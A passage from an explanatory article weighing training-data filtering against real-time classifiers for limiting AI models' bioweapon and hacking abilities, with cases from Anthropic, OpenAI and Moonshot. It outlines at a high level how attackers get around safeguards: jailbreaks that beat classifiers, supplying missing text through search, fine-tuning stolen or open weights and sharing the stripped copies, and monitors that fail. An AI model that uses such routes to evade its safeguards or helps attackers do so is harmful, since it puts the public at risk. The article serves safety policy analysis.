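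Wei gave no figures, but his "relatively small effects" could easily describe a result like the one from August. Removing a third of a model's lead on a quiz is worthwhile if the filter has no drawbacks, but two-thirds of the lead remains. The test in Anthropic's safety policy is whether a model can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or use such a weapon, not how much knowledge it has lost. A model that has lost a third of its quiz knowledge might still provide that help, particularly if it can search the web.

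The two accounts also seem to disagree about how much filtering harms science, but they concern different filters. The August filter was narrow, and Chen and colleagues measured its side effects with exam questions. Wei was describing a filter broad enough to make a model truly unhelpful with weapons. A model trained with such a filter might still answer most exam questions but lack what a working virologist needs. O'Brien and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because their tests of harmless biology left out virology.

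Wei wasn't sure the reduced risk would be worth the loss to medicine and biology. He thought the balance could be different for subjects that few legitimate users need, such as how to control untrustworthy AI systems. Chen and colleagues had also suggested filtering out papers that describe how an AI could deceive its developers.

### What is known about Claude Opus 4

According to a comment on an online forum, Anthropic had already filtered some CBRN text out of the training data for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The commenter wrote that the company did this to keep the model below a safety threshold, but that the model did not end up clearly below it.

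Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) says the company had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, so it released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution. For the training data, the same document mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including removing duplicates and classification, but doesn't specify what the classifiers looked for. Anthropic describes the training data of a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in similarly general terms. The claim that the company filtered weapons text for Opus 4, hoping to keep it below the threshold, remains unconfirmed.

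Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that the filter had no effect. As with Evo 2, there are no published results from an otherwise identical model trained without the filter.

### Classifiers that watch the conversation

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company introduced with Opus 4. The most important are Constitutional Classifiers, language models that read the user's messages and Claude's replies in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. Anthropic wrote down which uses it prohibits, which it allows even though they are close to dangerous ones, and which are clearly harmless. It then generated examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons.

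Slower, more accurate classifiers look for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. It exempts some vetted organisations from the blocking so that scientists can do legitimate work on sensitive subjects. Its list of safeguards for the released model doesn't include filtering the training data.

The classifiers suit the misuse that worries Anthropic most, in which an amateur seeks help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. The company expects an amateur to need this much help because its advisers described making such a weapon as demanding, prone to failure and often held up at particular steps. It doesn't aim to block single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent. Filtering the training data, by contrast, removes facts, many of which a determined person could find elsewhere.

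Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives some evidence that the classifiers work. In a public challenge, participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they took an average of about 50 hours. Anthropic warns that the deployed version may be easier to get past because it uses smaller classifiers and is designed to raise fewer false alarms. The company also acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little help from a model.

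The table compares the two safeguards on four ways of getting weapons knowledge out of a model.

| What the attacker does | Filtered training data | Classifiers on the company's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a jailbreak to get the model to answer from memory | Helps if the knowledge is really missing | Help unless the jailbreak gets past them too |
| Pastes in the missing text or has the model search for it | Hardly helps | Can block the answer |
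| Has the model work the answer out | Helps if the model can't manage it | Can block the answer |
| Fine-tunes a stolen or downloaded copy | Helps until the attacker restores the knowledge | Don't help, because the attacker doesn't have to run them |

Classifiers cover the middle two rows because they check what the model writes, wherever the content came from. They are also easier to correct. Anthropic says it can often adjust them within one to ten days of learning about a jailbreak, whereas a developer who finds a gap in a pretraining filter has to retrain the model.

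### What critics asked

O'Brien welcomed Wei's account but thought people should see more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. He asked how much dangerous ability the filters had removed relative to the loss in neighbouring science, and whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or something more careful. He also asked whether it had tested the models with quizzes or with realistic tasks set by experts, and whether it had run the experiments at all or extrapolated from simpler ones. His last question was whether the company had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In his own project, adding extra general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

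If replacement documents can preserve most of the useful biology, the choice between safety and science is less stark than Wei suggested. But documents about general biology can't teach a model the virology that the filter was designed to remove, and some scientists need that virology.

Another participant in the discussion objected that much of Wei's case was prediction. Wei wrote that Anthropic "could have made more progress" with more research, which suggests it stopped early. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but a company can reasonably stop work on one safeguard when another looks more promising.

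O'Brien suggested a way to filter training data without hindering science. A company could offer a model trained on filtered data to more than 99% of its users, who would hardly notice what was missing. It could then train a copy further on the deleted material and give that copy only to registered users such as biologists. He says a filtered model can learn the missing subject given enough data. But in his team's experiments, the filtered models were still well behind the unfiltered one after fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, so the second version might need a lot more. GRAM, the method with removable modules, could provide both versions from a single training run.

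Anthropic's exemptions for vetted organisations already achieve something similar with one model, but that model still has the knowledge, and only the classifiers prevent most users from getting at it. Two models would be safer if a jailbreak defeated the classifiers. They would also cost more to maintain, and a scientist who had not registered would get worse answers and might not realise why.

### Whether a monitor makes filtering redundant

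One reply in the same discussion generalized Wei's point about tools. Suppose a filter removed every trace of weapons knowledge and did no other damage. The model could still find the material through a web search and reason about it. To prevent this, the developer would have to train the model not to do so, or monitor what it does. But a monitor that could reliably stop a model from using dangerous text it had just found could also stop it from repeating the same content from memory, which would make the filter unnecessary.

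The argument works if the monitor is reliable, but monitors sometimes fail, and then it matters whether the model already knows the answer. A model trained on filtered data has to search for the material, which gives the monitor another chance to detect the attempt, or work it out at length, which Rathi and Radford also count as an advantage. The filter also keeps some value if someone steals the parameters. It is therefore useful as a backup. A narrow filter with almost no drawbacks is worth having even if it helps only occasionally, but removing a large part of biology for the sake of a backup is much harder to justify.

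In October 2026 O'Brien reconsidered his team's argument that a model adds little for an attacker who already has a search tool. He wrote that he had been thinking too much about the chatbots of 2025. He knows how to program, but AI agents that run his experiments round the clock still help him enormously. If agents help an expert that much with a subject he already knows, an amateur's access to the documents is a poor measure of how much agents would help the amateur.

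### Whether a model could work it out again

Other participants argued that a sufficiently intelligent model could work out how to make these weapons from general physics, chemistry and biology, since the people who invented them couldn't read about them either. A user might only have to describe what the weapon should do, without naming it, much as someone can get a picture of a tiger by asking for a big striped cat.

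A sceptic replied that there seemed to be no evidence that better generalisation was making filters less effective. Another participant argued that working something out by reasoning is probably disproportionately hard if the whole pattern is missing from what you know. The experiments on medicine and viral proteins support the sceptics, but only for small models that couldn't reason at length. Much stronger models have since solved open problems in mathematics, where a computer can check each step.

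The inventors also had laboratories to test their ideas. Without a laboratory, a strong model might work out the principle behind a weapon but not the practical details that decide whether an attempt succeeds. A filter is best at removing such details, but a search engine can supply them if someone has published them.

### When anyone can download the model

Wei's reasoning depends on Anthropic running Claude on its own servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out any classifier that came with it, so the developer has to rely on changes it made to the model before release.

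OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the company's statement that it removed harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with filters it had already used for GPT-4o. GPT-4o was a closed model, so filtering isn't limited to open ones. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, told Goldman that the leading companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

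Experts on open-weight models favour filtering more than Wei does. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out research priorities agreed at a meeting in Singapore, and call the curation and filtering of training data "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". They also want developers to share filters for weapons-related content. Filtering can rank first even though filtered knowledge is easy to restore, because the other safeguards are even easier to remove.

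*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends using several safeguards together. The framework, from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight model developer Z.AI, describes filtering as one of the most durable defences available. It recommends other safeguards as well because filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies through a search tool.

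The framework overstates the evidence that filtered models resist fine-tuning far better than models with safeguards added later. It cites three studies, but Chen and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning in one of them, the August 2025 experiment. Another is Maini and colleagues' work on toxic text. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked a model from that study, they found it only slightly more resistant than an unfiltered one. The claim therefore rests mainly on O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiment.

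Tse and colleagues also point out that attackers can share their work. A skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version for anyone to download. If restoring an open-weight model's missing knowledge would cost an amateur 10,000 dollars, leaving that knowledge out protects against amateurs only until one capable group spends the money and uploads the result. The recovery costs in the experiments are therefore better read as the cost of the first restored copy.

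For this reason, the framework recommends lower danger thresholds for open-weight models and suggests testing what a well-equipped attacker could get out of the model after fine-tuning it. It also recommends releasing some models in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, letting vetted security partners test it before the company published the parameters.

O'Brien has become less optimistic about open-weight models as well. In October 2026 he worried that his paper had been too optimistic and that companies might treat filtering as a complete solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a while but not to keep working as models improve, and he wants developers to invest in ways of making a model resist learning the forbidden subject or reasoning about it.

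### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is harder to remove from training data than biological weapons, because finding a security flaw mostly takes careful reading of code. Suppose a program copies a user's name into a space reserved for 20 characters but never checks how long the name is. A programmer trying to make the program reliable has to notice the missing check, and so does an attacker. Deleting every text about hacking would still leave the model with millions of examples of careful programming, from which it could learn to find such flaws.

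Turning such a flaw into a working attack takes more specialised knowledge, which a filter might remove. But with software the model can practise, because a computer can run an attack in a test environment and check whether it worked. A developer who trains a model by trial and error may therefore teach it to attack software without giving it any text on the subject.

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried to reduce this ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October 2026. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company found security material in the data for mid-training, a later stage of pretraining, and in the tasks on which the model learned by trial and error. Moonshot removed this material from both and kept the general programming material.

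The restrictions had a modest effect. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, K3.1 Pro succeeded on 81.0% of the company's internal tests of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. K3.1 Pro also did better than its predecessor, so a year of filtering would not have kept the company's models from getting better at hacking. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the figures. According to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026), the company admits the model can still identify security flaws but claims that other advanced models are better at it.

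The drop may matter more than it seems, because the filtered model failed twice as often. If an attack required five such independent successes in a row, the unfiltered model would complete it 61% of the time and the filtered one 35%. The gap would be much smaller for an attacker who could retry each step. The experiment also can't show how much hacking ability comes from ordinary programming. The reports mention filtering only in later stages of training, so the model may have learned a good deal about security from its pretraining data.

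Moonshot planned to publish the model's parameters by 4 November. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that British and American government testers found the earlier Kimi K3 well behind the best models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't depend on refusals, which may be why Moonshot turned to the training data even though hacking overlaps with programming.

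Anthropic has also tried to limit a model's hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that the company released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and acknowledged it was less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which it had given only to selected technology and security companies. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities. The statement doesn't specify whether these efforts involved filtering data.

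The restrictions may have had some effect. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, summarises Anthropic's tests as showing that Opus 4.7 was about as good at hacking as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, despite being more capable overall. But a model can improve at most things and not at hacking for many reasons, and Anthropic has not published results for an otherwise identical model without the restrictions. Besides the restrictions, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that detect and block high-risk requests.
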